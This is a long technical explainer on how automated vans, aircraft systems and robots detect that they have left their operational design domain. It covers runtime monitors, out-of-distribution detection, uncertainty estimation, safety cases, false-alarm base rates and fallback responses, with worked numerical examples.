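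Here v is the speed, t the reaction time (half a second) and a the deceleration under braking (4 m/s² on a wet road). To find the highest safe speed for a given visibility, the engineer can solve the formula for v:

v = a(√(t² + 2d/a) − t)

With 50 metres of visibility, the highest safe speed is 4 × (√25.25 − 0.5), or about 18.1 m/s (65 km/h). The maker could therefore replace the fixed limit with one that lowers the permitted speed as visibility falls, so that the van could keep working, more slowly, in mist that would otherwise stop it.

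On ice that allows braking of only 2 m/s², the van needs 110 metres to stop from 20 m/s, but the monitor reports nothing because visibility hasn't changed. If a stalled car comes into view 60 metres ahead, the van will hit it at about 14 m/s (51 km/h). The variable speed limit doesn't solve this either, because it allows 18.1 m/s when visibility is 50 metres, and the van needs 91 metres to stop from that speed on the ice.

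Adding a minimum grip to the ODD would help only if the van could measure grip. Braking gently at 1 m/s² shows only that the road allows at least that much. To find the maximum, the van would have to brake until its tyres began to slip. A cautious alternative is to use air temperature, which is easier to measure. Below 3°C, the monitor could assume braking of 2 m/s² and, with 60 metres of visibility, cap the speed at 14.5 m/s. The van would then drive unnecessarily slowly on many cold, dry nights, and it could still meet ice on a bridge when the air was at 4°C.

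### Seeing a limit approach

ISO calls for monitoring that predicts when a system is approaching the boundary of its operational design domain (ODD), early enough to leave a time buffer. When the system is about to leave the ODD, it should begin moving to a minimal risk condition, ask a human to take over, or switch to a degraded mode. *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* (2026) describes monitoring that detects an approaching limit and reduces what the vehicle attempts before its normal performance becomes unsafe.

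The simplest forecast extends the current trend. If visibility is 80 metres and falling by half a metre per second, it will reach the 70-metre threshold in 20 seconds. The van will cover 400 metres in that time, so it can pull into a lay-by 300 metres ahead before visibility reaches the threshold. If the monitor responded only at the threshold, the van would already be 100 metres past the lay-by.

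Maps give earlier warning of limits that concern the road. If a system is restricted to motorways, the map shows where the motorway ends, and a van travelling at 20 m/s has 100 seconds to prepare from 2 kilometres away. If the forecast is for weather outside the system's limits, the fleet manager can keep the van in the depot. ISO also expects tests to cover what the system does outside the boundary, such as whether it can be switched on there.

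Neither maps nor trends help much with a bank of fog in a dip in the road. Visibility might fall from 200 metres to 40 in two seconds, with no sign of the drop in the last minute's readings. The van would have to respond after it had already exceeded its limits.

### Separate thresholds for leaving and returning

Conditions often hover around a limit. In *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability*, Brettin, Salem and colleagues (2026) give the example of a system that is inside its operational design domain (ODD) only when humidity is below 90%. If humidity stays close to 90%, the system may switch rapidly between being inside and outside its ODD. They leave analysis of this switching to future work and suggest control engineering may help.

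Control engineers commonly use two thresholds, a method called hysteresis. A thermostat, for example, turns the heating on at one temperature and off at a slightly higher one. The van could declare an exit when visibility falls below 70 metres and return to normal driving only when it rises above 80. The table shows how this would work with seven successive readings.

| Visibility reading | One threshold at 70 m | Exit below 70 m, return above 80 m |
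|---|---|---|
| 74 m | Inside | Inside |
| 69 m | Outside | Outside |
| 71 m | Inside | Outside |
| 68 m | Outside | Outside |
| 72 m | Inside | Outside |
| 79 m | Inside | Outside |
| 82 m | Inside | Inside |

The van changes state four times with one threshold but twice with two thresholds. If each change starts or cancels a stop, the van with one threshold will brake and accelerate repeatedly in the fog with traffic behind it.

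The gap between the exit and return thresholds has to lie on the safe side of the limit. An exit threshold of 50 metres and a return threshold of 60 would also reduce the switching, but the van could then drive at 20 m/s with only 50 metres of visibility and hit a stalled car at about 9 m/s. The safer arrangement loses some working time, because a van that has stopped must still wait at 75 metres of visibility, even though one that never crossed the exit threshold can keep driving in the same fog.

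### An exit that the monitor misses

Brettin and colleagues describe three things that can happen when an ADS reaches the edge of its ODD. It may hand over control as planned, for example to a remote operator. It may detect the boundary and begin a minimal risk manoeuvre, which brings the vehicle to a minimal risk condition. In both cases it acts while still inside its ODD, where its designers have made sure that it can stop safely. In the third case, the monitor misses the boundary and the ADS keeps driving outside its ODD.

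An automated driving system may show no sign of trouble when it first leaves its operational design domain (ODD). Brettin and colleagues imagine a system that can still drive outside its ODD but can no longer carry out a minimal risk manoeuvre. If something then fails, the vehicle enters what they call an undefined state, for which nobody has designed a response that is sure to work, and whether it stops safely could be "a matter of luck".

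The van on ice, for example, could drive along an empty road at 20 m/s without trouble until its radar fails. The fallback software then chooses a stopping place 60 metres ahead, just behind a queue of cars, because its calculation still uses a braking rate of 4 m/s². The van needs 110 metres to stop, so it hits the queue. Fallback is supposed to protect people when normal driving fails, but here both rely on the same wrong assumption about the road.

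An automated van may leave its operational design domain (ODD), the conditions it was designed to operate in, and return without anyone noticing. Brettin and colleagues note that a vehicle working near a boundary could cross it many times unnoticed. If nothing goes wrong while the van is outside its ODD, the trip looks ordinary in the log. A long record of trips without accidents is therefore weak evidence that the monitor detects when the van leaves its ODD.

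### A safety argument for automated trucks

A maker needs better grounds than that for believing that its vehicles detect ODD exits. It can set them out in a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (Loba, Graubohm and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example for automated trucks that drive between logistics hubs. The trucks' ODD includes motorways and slip roads and excludes heavy snowfall.

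The main claim, labelled G1, is that a truck does not cause unreasonable risk when it leaves its ODD. Three claims support it:

- G1.1: the truck correctly determines the value of each ODD condition. Loba and colleagues divide this into one claim about the type of road and another about snowfall.
- G1.2: the truck compares those values with the permitted ones and correctly classifies an ODD exit.
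- G1.3: once the truck has classified an exit, it actually performs a minimal risk manoeuvre.

Each claim can fail while the others hold. In a blizzard, a truck might mistake heavy snow for light snow, and G1.1 would fail. Another might measure the snow correctly but compare it with the wrong limit, and G1.2 would fail. A third might correctly recognize that it has exceeded its limits but keep driving because the message never reaches the software that plans the stop.

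Loba and colleagues started from a general template that contained only the first two supporting claims. They added G1.3 to show how a team should extend an argument when it finds a gap, and they say that such a gap means the template itself needs correcting. Without G1.3, the argument could show that a truck recognises a blizzard without showing that the truck responds to it.

Loba and colleagues also want the maker to keep testing the argument after release with safety performance indicators, which measure whether a claim still holds. For the snowfall claim, they suggest the false negative rate, the share of heavy snowfall that the trucks fail to detect. If the rate exceeds a set threshold, the team looks for the cause. It may conclude that the threshold rested on a poor assumption and adjust it. If the trucks really are missing too much snow, the team may have to narrow the ODD or change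 the sensors. For G1.3, the indicator is the share of triggered manoeuvres that end in a minimal risk condition.

The example illustrates a method and includes no measured rates of how well any truck detects snow. A truck that misses heavy snow cannot report the miss, so to measure those rates the maker needs an independent record to compare with the truck's logs, such as data from roadside weather stations or notes from people reviewing the video.

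The test also needs many snowstorms. Suppose the trucks meet 20 independent snowstorms and detect all of them. At the usual 95% confidence level, the true miss rate could still be almost 14%, because 0.86 to the 20th power is about 0.05. To support a claim that the miss rate is below 1%, the trucks would have to detect about 300 storms in a row. A small fleet could take many winters to meet that many.

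The team needs some freedom to adjust the threshold because early assumptions will sometimes be wrong, but a team under commercial pressure could respond to every bad result by relaxing it. Somebody outside the team should probably have to approve each change.

### Limits derived from operating data

Experts can't always write down the limits. Dario and colleagues observe that engineers often use learned models because they cannot fully specify the operating conditions. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (Christensen, Köster and colleagues, 2026) proposes deriving an operational design domain (ODD) from records of past operation.

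Each record is a point that represents one combination of conditions, such as an altitude and a speed. The method places a bell-shaped curve over each point, with a height of 1 at the point itself that falls towards 0 with distance. For any new condition x, it combines the heights of all the curves into a score:

α(x) = 1 − (1 − α₁(x)) × (1 − α₂(x)) × …

Suppose a drone has two records, from flights in winds of 6 and 7 m/s, and each curve has a standard deviation of 1 m/s. In a wind of 8 m/s, the curves have heights of 0.14 and 0.61, and the combined score is 1 − 0.86 × 0.39, or about 0.66. At 10 m/s, the score is about 0.01. If the threshold is 0.5, the derived ODD includes 8 m/s and excludes 10 m/s.

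In the full method, the width of each curve depends on how close the neighbouring records are, so an isolated record has little influence. If developers know that certain conditions lie outside the ODD, the method narrows the most influential curves until those conditions score below a chosen maximum. Developers set the threshold using records they kept aside, so that no more than a chosen share of similar future conditions will be wrongly classified as outside the ODD.

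Christensen and colleagues tested this on two experimental components of an aircraft collision-avoidance system, one for vertical and one for horizontal manoeuvres. Both had a known ODD to check the results against. They built the new limits from 622,110 recorded states for the vertical component and 385,925 for the horizontal one. They then generated a million test conditions, some spread across a range slightly wider than the known ODD and others close to recorded states.

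More than 99% of the conditions that the method accepted were inside the known operational design domain (ODD). If it had accepted every condition, the share would have been 79% for the vertical component and 74% for the horizontal one. But with a threshold set to exclude 10% of similar future conditions by mistake, the method accepted only 59% of the permitted test conditions for the vertical component and 46% for the horizontal one. The recorded states did not cover large parts of the known ODD, so the method had no basis for including them.

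The researchers also tested whether the method would wrongly accept conditions inside a hole in the ODD. They removed a region from the vertical component's data and treated it as forbidden. A convex hull, the tightest shape without dents that encloses all the data, wrongly accepted 55% of test points from that region. The new method accepted 4.2%, and 0.55% when it was given the region's recorded points as examples of forbidden conditions.

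These limits could also be used in a runtime monitor. The score falls gradually as conditions move away from the records, so a monitor could issue a warning before the score reached the threshold. The 10% allowance would be far too high for a live alarm, because at one check a second, ordinary operation would produce about six false alarms a minute. A smaller allowance would lower the threshold, so the monitor would accept more conditions further from anything on record.

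More basically, Christensen and colleagues acknowledge that the derived ODD reflects where the data are dense, not which conditions are safe. Unsafe conditions in the records stay inside the limits. Missed ODD exits make this worse. Suppose vans cross icy roads on a hundred nights without an accident, and nobody notices the ice. The company then adds those cold, wet nights to its data as normal operation, and the derived limits permit more of them. Christensen and colleagues offer their method as a supplement to expert limits and as one piece of evidence in a wider safety case.

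*Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) instead looks for the conditions in a training dataset under which an object detector works reliably, and expresses them as an ODD that people can read. A condition is listed only if the detector works reliably under it, however often it occurs in the data, and an engineer who knows about ice can read the list and object. But a detector may reliably detect a stalled car on an icy road, so an ODD based only on detection could still allow the van to drive where it can't stop in time.

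## How can a machine notice a condition that nobody listed?

No stored limit covers a washed-out bridge, whether experts wrote the limits or derived them from past trips. But the van's software can check for signs that something is wrong without identifying the cause. The camera image may differ from the training data, the software's answer may be uncertain, two sensors may give conflicting readings, or the trip may go worse than planned.

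Monitors for these signs all work roughly the same way. They turn some input into a number, called the score, and raise an alarm when the score passes a threshold.

| Sign | Input | Score | Alarm when | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from training data | Image, or features the model extracts from it | Distance to the nearest group of training examples | Distance exceeds that of nearly all ordinary images | A new object shares the features of a familiar one |
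| Uncertainty | The model's output | Highest probability, or spread among several models | Probability is too low or spread too wide | The model gives a wrong answer with high probability |
| Disagreement | Two sensors, or a sensor and a physical prediction | Gap relative to the expected error | Gap is far larger than normal error | One cause misleads both sides |
| Poor progress | Predicted and actual course of the task | Balance of good and bad outcomes in simulated runs | Balance falls below a set standard | The simulation leaves out the danger |

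### Distance from the training data

An image classifier, which assigns each picture to one of several classes, first reduces the picture x to a list of numbers called features, written z. During development, engineers calculate the mean features μ_c of each class c. They also calculate a covariance matrix Σ, which records how widely the features vary and which ones vary together. The score for a new picture is its squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class:

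D²(x) = min over c of (z − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_c)

The inverse matrix Σ⁻¹ gives less weight to features that vary a lot in ordinary pictures. Suppose a model has two unrelated features with standard deviations of 1 and 10, and a new picture differs from the nearest class mean by 4 in each. The feature that normally varies little adds 16 to the score (4²/1²), and the other adds only 0.16 (4²/10²), for a total of 16.16. If both features are normally distributed, about 1% of ordinary pictures score above 9.2, so a monitor with a threshold of 9.2 would raise an alarm for this picture.

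Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, object that this score shows only whether a picture's features are unusual, while the engineer wants to know whether the picture comes from outside the training distribution. They trained a classifier on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then gave it pictures of dogs. The classifier had never needed features that separate cats from dogs, so the dogs' features overlapped with the cats'. They measured detection by AUROC, the chance that a random unfamiliar picture is scored as more unusual than a random familiar one. The Mahalanobis distance achieved 0.537, where guessing would give 0.5. A van could have the same problem with a flooded road if its model relies on features that floodwater shares with wet tarmac.

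Even when the features contain the difference between familiar and unfamiliar pictures, irrelevant features can hide it. Li and colleagues found that keeping only the most useful combinations of features improved the AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average. But they needed examples of the unfamiliar pictures to choose those combinations, and a choice that helped with one collection made detection worse on others. Detection improved slowly as models got larger. On a difficult test, the largest model, trained on internet-scale data, still had over 5% error because some familiar and unfamiliar pictures had indistinguishable features.

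### The model's own uncertainty

A classifier usually gives each class a probability, and the simplest monitor raises an alarm when the highest probability is too low. These probabilities add up to 100% across the classes the model was trained on, so they show which of those classes fits best. An overturned trailer is not a road sign, a pedestrian or a car, but it might fit "road sign" so much better than the other two that "road sign" gets a probability of 97%.

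Li and colleagues tested 14 models with several scores of this kind. With thresholds that accepted 95% of familiar pictures, the monitors also accepted more than 60% of unfamiliar ones on average. They could barely distinguish unfamiliar pictures from familiar ones containing several objects, because the latter may have several right answers, which lowers their highest probability.

An ensemble is a group of models that developers train separately for the same task, for example from different random starting points. Suppose five models estimate the distance to the car ahead. Their estimates range from 48 to 52 metres on an ordinary road, but from 20 to 90 metres in front of the overturned trailer. A monitor that allows a spread of up to 15 metres would raise an alarm at the trailer.

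The spread of an ensemble's predictions helps separate two kinds of uncertainty. If every model gives a blurred shape a 50% chance of being a cyclist, the picture itself is ambiguous, which is called aleatoric uncertainty. If half the models give 100% and the other half give 0%, the average is still 50%, but the uncertainty is about which model is right. Ensembles are supposed to reveal this second kind, called epistemic uncertainty, in unfamiliar conditions.

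However, the models may all make the same mistake, since they usually learn from the same data. Li and colleagues also point out that epistemic uncertainty shrinks as developers add familiar data, because fewer different models then fit the data. With unlimited data the uncertainty would vanish, although unfamiliar inputs would still exist. In their experiment with aeroplanes, dogs and trucks, a method that estimates this uncertainty became worse at detecting unfamiliar pictures as the training set grew.

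Conformal prediction gives a more exact guarantee. The developers set aside, say, 99 ordinary pictures and measure how badly the model's answer fits each one. They sort these misfit scores from lowest to highest and take the 95th as a cut-off. For a new picture, the software lists every class whose misfit score is no higher than the cut-off. If the new picture comes from the same source as the 99, the list contains the right class at least 95% of the time. A monitor can raise an alarm when the list is empty or contains classes that call for different actions, such as "shadow" and "pedestrian".

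The guarantee is useful inside the operational design domain (ODD), but it depends on the new picture resembling the ones the developers set aside. There is no reason to expect that resemblance in a condition that nobody listed, so the list of classes could contain only a single, incorrect class.

### Disagreement between sensors, or with physics

When a bridge is missing, the van's map still shows a road surface 40 metres ahead, but its lidar detects none. A monitor that compares the map with the lidar readings can then raise an alarm. Thick fog could also stop the lidar from detecting the road, but the van has good reason to slow down in either case.

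The van can also compare its own motion with a physical prediction. Suppose it brakes hard on what its software treats as an ordinary wet road. The software expects a deceleration of 4 m/s², with a standard deviation of 0.5, but the road is icy and the van measures only 2. The usual score is the squared gap divided by the expected variance:

(4 − 2)² / 0.5² = 16

On roads where the prediction is right, about 1% of readings would score above 6.6, so a monitor with that threshold would detect a problem even if nobody had listed ice. With several sensors, engineers use the Mahalanobis formula again, but apply it to the gaps instead of the picture's features.

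*Using Surprise Index for Competency Assessment in Autonomous Decision-Making* (2023) addresses a problem with such tests. A rare event and an event that the model can't explain may look alike. The surprise index is the total probability the model assigns to all outcomes no more likely than the one observed. For the icy road, it is about 0.00006. One value this low might be bad luck, but several in a row suggest that the model of the road is wrong.

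However, gentle braking doesn't reveal the ice, so the van may detect it only when it brakes hard for a stalled car. The score also depends on the expected error. If the engineers had set the standard deviation at 2 m/s² to avoid false alarms, the icy road would score only 1. Sensors that share a weakness, such as two cameras behind the same muddy windscreen, may also agree when both are wrong.

In *World Model Robustness via Surprise Recognition* (2025), a learned world model predicts what will happen next, and the software rejects sensor inputs that are too surprising given that prediction. In tests that included self-driving tasks in the CARLA simulator, this kept driving stable under many kinds of sensor corruption. The method suits a camera that has started to produce noise, but at the missing bridge the surprising reading comes from the lidar and is correct. A van that rejected that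 reading as too surprising would drive into the river, so a maker would need some other way to tell a broken sensor from a real change in the world.

### Checking whether the task is going as expected

Other researchers ask whether the whole robot is likely to succeed at its task. Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations*, call their version machine self-confidence. The term refers to a set of calculated indicators, and nothing in it requires the robot to feel confident. They divide it into five factors:

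- the outcomes the robot can expect from its plan
- the quality of the software that makes the plan
- how well the robot's model matches the world
- how well its goals match what the user wants
- its record on similar tasks

They worked out how to calculate two of the indicators, those for expected outcomes and planning software, and tested them in simulation on a delivery robot that has to avoid an adversary. They discuss the other three indicators but leave their calculation to future work. One of those three is the match between the model and the world, which matters most when a bridge is missing.

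The robot simulates its task many times to assess expected outcomes. In *Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance* (2022), a robot runs 100 simulations and compares the rewards above a cut-off with those below it. This gives a score from −1 to 1, with five labels from "very bad" to "very good". If 90 simulated deliveries end 10 points above the cut-off and 10 end 50 points below it, the gains average 9 points over all the runs and the losses average 5. One simple way to calculate the score is to divide the difference by the sum, which gives 4/14, or 0.29. That falls in the "good" range even though one delivery in ten goes badly wrong, so somebody has to choose the cut-off and the penalties carefully.

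A forecast made before the robot sets out can become out of date during the trip. Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir's *Dynamic Competency Self-Assessment for Autonomous Agents* (2023) therefore has the robot compare its observations with its predictions as it works. When a quick statistical test detects that they no longer match, the robot repeats the slower assessment. The paper tests this method on a simulated delivery task. Their later paper, *Event-triggered robot self-assessment to aid in autonomy adjustment* (2024), applies the idea to deciding how much autonomy a robot should have at a given moment.

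In *Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment Using Assumption-Alignment Tracking* (2023), Cao, Gautam and colleagues track whether the assumptions behind a robot's decisions still hold. The van's planner, for instance, assumes that the road continues past the next bend and that the brakes will slow the van as usual. Nobody has to list floods, landslides and missing bridges separately, because each of them breaks the assumption that the road continues. But someone has to recognise the assumption first, which is unlikely for one as obvious as the road not being hollow, and the van needs a sensor that can test it.

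A robot can also ask for help. *Robotic self-assessment of competence* (Burghouts, Huizing and Neerincx, 2020) describes a robot that first checks whether it knows its surroundings. If it does, it estimates its competence from earlier experience. Otherwise, it asks a human whether it is competent there. Results on real data from a robot moving through various environments support the method, but a van travelling at 20 m/s can't wait long for a human to answer.

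*iAm.md* (2026) applies self-assessment to a software agent that writes programs for a simulated TIAGo, a mobile robot with an arm. The agent gets a document relating its plans to the robot it controls, and it keeps checks derived from earlier failures. With the document, the agent picked up a can and placed it on a sofa in about 50 minutes. Without it, the agent had not finished when it reached its 110-minute limit. Successful grasps rose from none in 19 attempts to four in 10. These are small numbers from a simulator, and they mainly show that a robot can avoid repeating failures it has already encountered.

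All these methods can give a good score just before an accident. On an icy, empty road, the van arrives at every junction on time until it has to stop. If it simulates a wet road instead of an icy one, it will brake successfully in all 100 simulations.

### Unfamiliar is not the same as unsafe

A monitor that detects only unfamiliar images would stop the robot for the harmless carnival confetti. It would also miss the danger to the cyclist hidden by low sun if hundreds of training pictures contained the same glare.

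*Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (2022) proposes that monitors should reject inputs outside the model's scope, meaning every input the model gets wrong, however familiar it looks. Which inputs should raise an alarm then depends on the model, and changes if the developers retrain it. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) uses the same standard to study how to choose a monitor's threshold, and notes that even the training data usually contain some pictures that the model gets wrong.

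*Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) proposes checking the internal features of a model used for landing by camera. The model's developers first identify the features its answers depend on. If those features are missing for a new image, the system should discard the answer, even if the image looks valid and the output looks certain. This might catch a model that is right by luck on one image and would be wrong on the next.

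The model can make an error without endangering people. The van's software might mistake a litter bin for a postbox, which makes no difference to safety if the van avoids both.

### Three monitors on one landing system

Dario and colleagues tested how much monitors of different kinds add to each other, using the system that finds a runway by camera. They put three in a row:

- An ODD monitor checked the aircraft's position and attitude against the written limits.
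- An out-of-distribution monitor measured four properties of each image: brightness, saturation, entropy (roughly, how varied the pixel values are) and the amount of edges. It rejected images with extreme values compared with the training set.
- A model-scope monitor recorded the model's internal values for correct detections during training and enclosed groups of them in boxes. It rejected new detections whose values fell outside every box.

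The test set contained 2,212 synthetic images of 79 runways that the model had not seen in training. The researchers counted a detection as correct only if the predicted box matched the real one closely, with an overlap of at least 70% of their combined area. By this strict standard, the model made an error on 20.2% of the images. Dario and colleagues report the results as shares of all the images:

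| Monitors | Wrong and rejected | Wrong but accepted | Correct but rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| ODD | 4.6% | 15.6% | 15.9% |
| Out-of-distribution | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% |
| Model-scope | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% |
| All three | 9.7% | 10.5% | 31.1% |

Together, the monitors caught nearly half of the errors, and each caught some that the others missed. But they rejected about 41% of all the images. Among the images they accepted, the error rate was about 18% (10.5/59.2), compared with 20% without a monitor.

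The results look even weaker when compared with random rejection. The out-of-distribution monitor rejected 19.1% of the images, and rejecting the same number at random would have caught about 3.9% instead of 4.1%. The ODD monitor also did only slightly better than chance. The model-scope monitor caught about twice as many errors as random rejection would have, which fits the idea that a monitor should look for the model's mistakes and not just for unusual conditions.

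The order reversed on deliberately degraded images. In the thickest artificial fog, the out-of-distribution monitor caught 96% of the model's errors, while the model-scope monitor caught 27%. However, the model was still right on about 71% of these foggy images, and the out-of-distribution monitor rejected 94% of those, so it rejected foggy images almost regardless of whether the model was right. With a frosted-glass effect of medium strength, it caught only about 16% of the errors, presumably because the effect left the four image properties close to normal.

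The experiment used a small detection model and deliberately simple monitors. It also used separate images, whereas a real approach produces a sequence of images that a monitor could check for consistency. More sophisticated designs may well perform better. Dario and colleagues conclude that, with the monitors they tested, the system is available too rarely for safety-critical use.

### Connecting uncertainty with known causes

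A monitor's score is more informative if the machine also considers the weather. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance, 2025) presents a way to combine the score with weather conditions for automated valet parking, in which a driver leaves the car at a drop-off point and the car parks itself.

One method starts with a hazard, such as hitting a pedestrian who was hidden behind an object. A fault tree breaks the hazard down into its causes until it reaches conditions the car can measure, such as rain, fog, light and speed. The method then converts the tree into a Bayesian network, a diagram in which the probability of each event depends on the events that lead to it. If an outcome requires two independent causes to occur together, the network multiplies their probabilities.

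The network also takes in how well the training data cover the relevant situations and how uncertain the model is. Monte Carlo dropout estimates the model's uncertainty by running the same model repeatedly with random parts switched off and measuring how much the answers vary. During operation, the car feeds the conditions it observes into the network, which calculates a confidence figure.

Suppose experts judge that, when the repeated runs agree, the object detector is right 99% of the time in clear air and 90% in fog. If the car estimates the chance of fog at 100%, the network gives a 90% chance that the detector is right, even though the detector's output alone looks as certain as on a clear day. If the car estimates the chance of fog at 50%, the network gives 94.5%, halfway between the two figures.

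Experts supply the first probabilities, and developers can use simulation data to refine both the probabilities and the limits of the ODD. Someone needs to check the refined limits, because two rules in the published example contradict each other. One places speeds above about 44 km/h outside the ODD. The other, for the same light, fog and sun conditions, places speeds above about 57 km/h inside it if the rain is not too heavy.

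Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance demonstrated the method in CARLA, with weather that changed during the drive. The demonstration shows that a car can calculate such a figure while driving, but does not measure how often a low figure precedes an error. The network has no entry for a cause that nobody put in the fault tree. It helps the van interpret fog, but can detect a missing bridge only through some other sign, such as unusual uncertainty in the model.

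### What mathematicians have proved about detection

*Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2022) proves that no single algorithm can learn from familiar data alone to detect every kind of unfamiliar input. In the paper, each detection problem pairs a familiar data source with an unfamiliar one. The algorithm gets examples only from the familiar source, then has to sort a mixture of both. Detection is learnable for a collection of pairs if one algorithm, given enough familiar examples, gets as close as anyone likes to the lowest achievable error on every pair.

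This is impossible if the collection includes every possible pair of sources, partly because the two sources in a pair can overlap. A photograph of a street with a cavity beneath it may be identical to one of a sound street. The best policy is to accept the image if hollow streets are very rare and to reject it if they are common. But a machine can't learn how common hollow streets are from photographs of sound streets alone.

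Detection can also be impossible when the sources never overlap. Fang and colleagues prove this for detectors of limited complexity that can accept infinitely many inputs. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) disproves a conjecture from that earlier work by showing that removing the limit on complexity doesn't solve the problem. Any set of training examples is consistent with infinitely many pairs of sources, and these pairs can differ on which source an unseen input comes from.

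Both teams also prove that detection is learnable under narrower conditions. Suppose every unfamiliar input lies more than a known distance τ from every familiar one. The algorithm can then accept anything within τ of a training example and reject everything else. It will never accept an unfamiliar input, and it will raise fewer false alarms as the training examples fill the familiar region. Garov and Chaudhuri show that if the familiar region also has a limited size, developers can calculate in advance how many examples they need.

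These conditions are plausible when the unfamiliar images differ clearly from the familiar ones in both content and style. They are much harder to establish for a van, because nobody knows the distance τ between a wet road and a flooded one, or which features to use to measure it. Fang and colleagues conclude that developers should not expect a universal detector and need different algorithms for different situations. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024), the longer version of their paper, reaches similar conclusions when success is measured by AUROC, which does not depend on a threshold.

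The theorems show that anyone who claims a monitor can detect unfamiliar inputs must specify which inputs and explain why they are far enough from the training data. They don't show that monitors are useless. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that existing methods may do well on benchmarks because the benchmark data have convenient properties. It is not known whether road data have them too. Even a perfect detector of this kind would identify only where an input came from, and the van would still need to determine whether it could drive safely.

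### Why most alarms about a rare danger are false

Suppose the van's monitor makes one decision per second, detects 95% of unsafe seconds, and raises false alarms in 1% of safe ones. That would be very good compared with the monitors on the landing system. But if only one second in 10,000 is unsafe, nearly all its alarms will be false.

In a million seconds of driving, or about 278 hours, 100 seconds are unsafe and the monitor detects 95 of them. Of the 999,900 safe seconds, it raises an alarm in 9,999. The share of alarms that are right is therefore

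95 / (95 + 9,999) = 0.94%

or fewer than one in 100. The van would have about 36 false alarms an hour, far too many for it to stop each time.

One remedy is to wait for three alarms in a row. If the errors are independent and the danger lasts long enough, the chance of three correct alarms is 0.95³, or about 86%, and the chance of three false ones is 0.01³, or one in a million. In a million seconds, the monitor would give about 86 correct triple alarms and one false one, so nearly 99% would be right. But it would miss 14% of the dangers instead of 5%.

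But the errors are rarely independent. If a strange shadow causes a false alarm, the shadow will probably still be there a second later. Suppose each false alarm has a 50% chance of being followed by another. The chance of three in a row is then 0.01 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25%, which gives about 2,500 false triple alarms in a million seconds. Even if waiting for three alarms loses none of the 95 correct detections, fewer than 4% of the triple alarms will be correct.

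Waiting also uses up distance. Suppose an overturned trailer 60 metres ahead, which the camera software doesn't recognise, sets off the first alarm. At 20 m/s on a wet road, the van can just stop in time if it reacts to that alarm. If it waits two more seconds for the third alarm, it has only 20 metres left. It covers 10 of those before the brakes act and hits the trailer at nearly 18 m/s.

The engineer could have the robot make ten decisions a second, so two further alarms would take only 0.2 seconds, but images a tenth of a second apart are almost identical, so their errors will be even more closely related. Combining signs that go wrong for different reasons helps more. For example, a shadow may confuse the camera software, but it won't affect the lidar in the same way. The engineer has to test how often the two fail together, because fog or spray could affect both.

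The share of alarms that are correct also depends on where the van drives. On a mountain road in winter, where one second in 100 might be unsafe, nearly half of the same monitor's single alarms would be right. A figure for how often a monitor's alarms are correct therefore means little without the conditions under which it was measured.

### What testing can and cannot show

If the van's monitor detects 300 independent dangers in a row, the company can be 95% confident that it misses no more than about one in 100, because a monitor with that miss rate would detect all 300 about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). One miss in the 300 would raise that limit to about 1.6%. In general, n trials without a miss rule out miss rates above roughly 3/n, so the company would need about 30,000 such trials to support a claim of one miss in 10,000.

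The trials have to be independent. Three hundred images from one snowstorm show the same snow, the same light and the same dirt on the lens, so they may provide little more evidence than a single trial. The trials also have to resemble the dangers the van will meet, and a company can't ensure that for dangers nobody has imagined.

Suppose one in ten real dangers is of a kind the test left out, and the monitor misses all of those. If it misses 1% of the others, it misses nearly 11% overall. Another 3,000 trials of the tested kinds would make the company more certain of the 1% figure but would not reveal the overall miss rate.

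Training a machine on one kind of surprise may help it little with another. Li and colleagues trained a model to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with an extra class for anything else, and used cups and skyscrapers as examples of that class. The model then put bottles and cans in the extra class, but it did not reliably do the same with hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines than like cups.

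*Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (2022) concludes that developers can't justify an absolute detection rate for data outside the intended use, because they have no representative sample of all such data. They can still measure how often a monitor raises false alarms, since they have plenty of ordinary data, and compare monitors on a chosen set of unusual data.

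Developers can justify a detection rate for a danger they know how to check for. In the paper's example, a learned component is meant for use in Germany. Suppose half of the cases outside its intended use arise because the car has left the country, and the car detects 99% of those. The developers can then claim to detect 49.5% of all cases outside the intended use. They may also add a monitor for unfamiliar images, which may well prevent accidents, but by this argument it doesn't raise the 49.5% they can claim.

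## What should a machine do once it finds itself outside its limits?

Once the van's monitor detects thick fog or a missing road surface, the van has to respond by slowing down, giving up some functions, asking a person for help, leaving the area or stopping. The table lists these responses from mildest to most drastic.

| Response | Example | What it needs | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
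| Slow down | Drive at 10 m/s in mist | A danger that shrinks with speed | Faster traffic runs into the van |
| Shed functions | Stop overtaking and take no new deliveries | Enough remaining functions to drive safely | The van needs to change lanes to get round a crash |
| Ask for help | Send pictures to a remote operator | A radio link, a free operator and time | Many vehicles ask at once |
| Leave the area | Turn back before a flooded street | A safe way out | The way out floods too |
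| Stop | Pull into a lay-by | A safe place to wait | The van blocks a live lane or sits in rising water |

The van does not have to try them in this order. In a sudden bank of fog it should brake at once, but if a storm is forecast for the afternoon it can return to the depot while conditions are still within its limits.

Slowing down helps a lot when the danger is something ahead, because stopping distance falls faster than speed. On a wet road the van needs 60 metres to stop from 20 m/s but only 17.5 metres from 10 m/s. Slowing down helps much less in deep water, which can carry away even a slow car.

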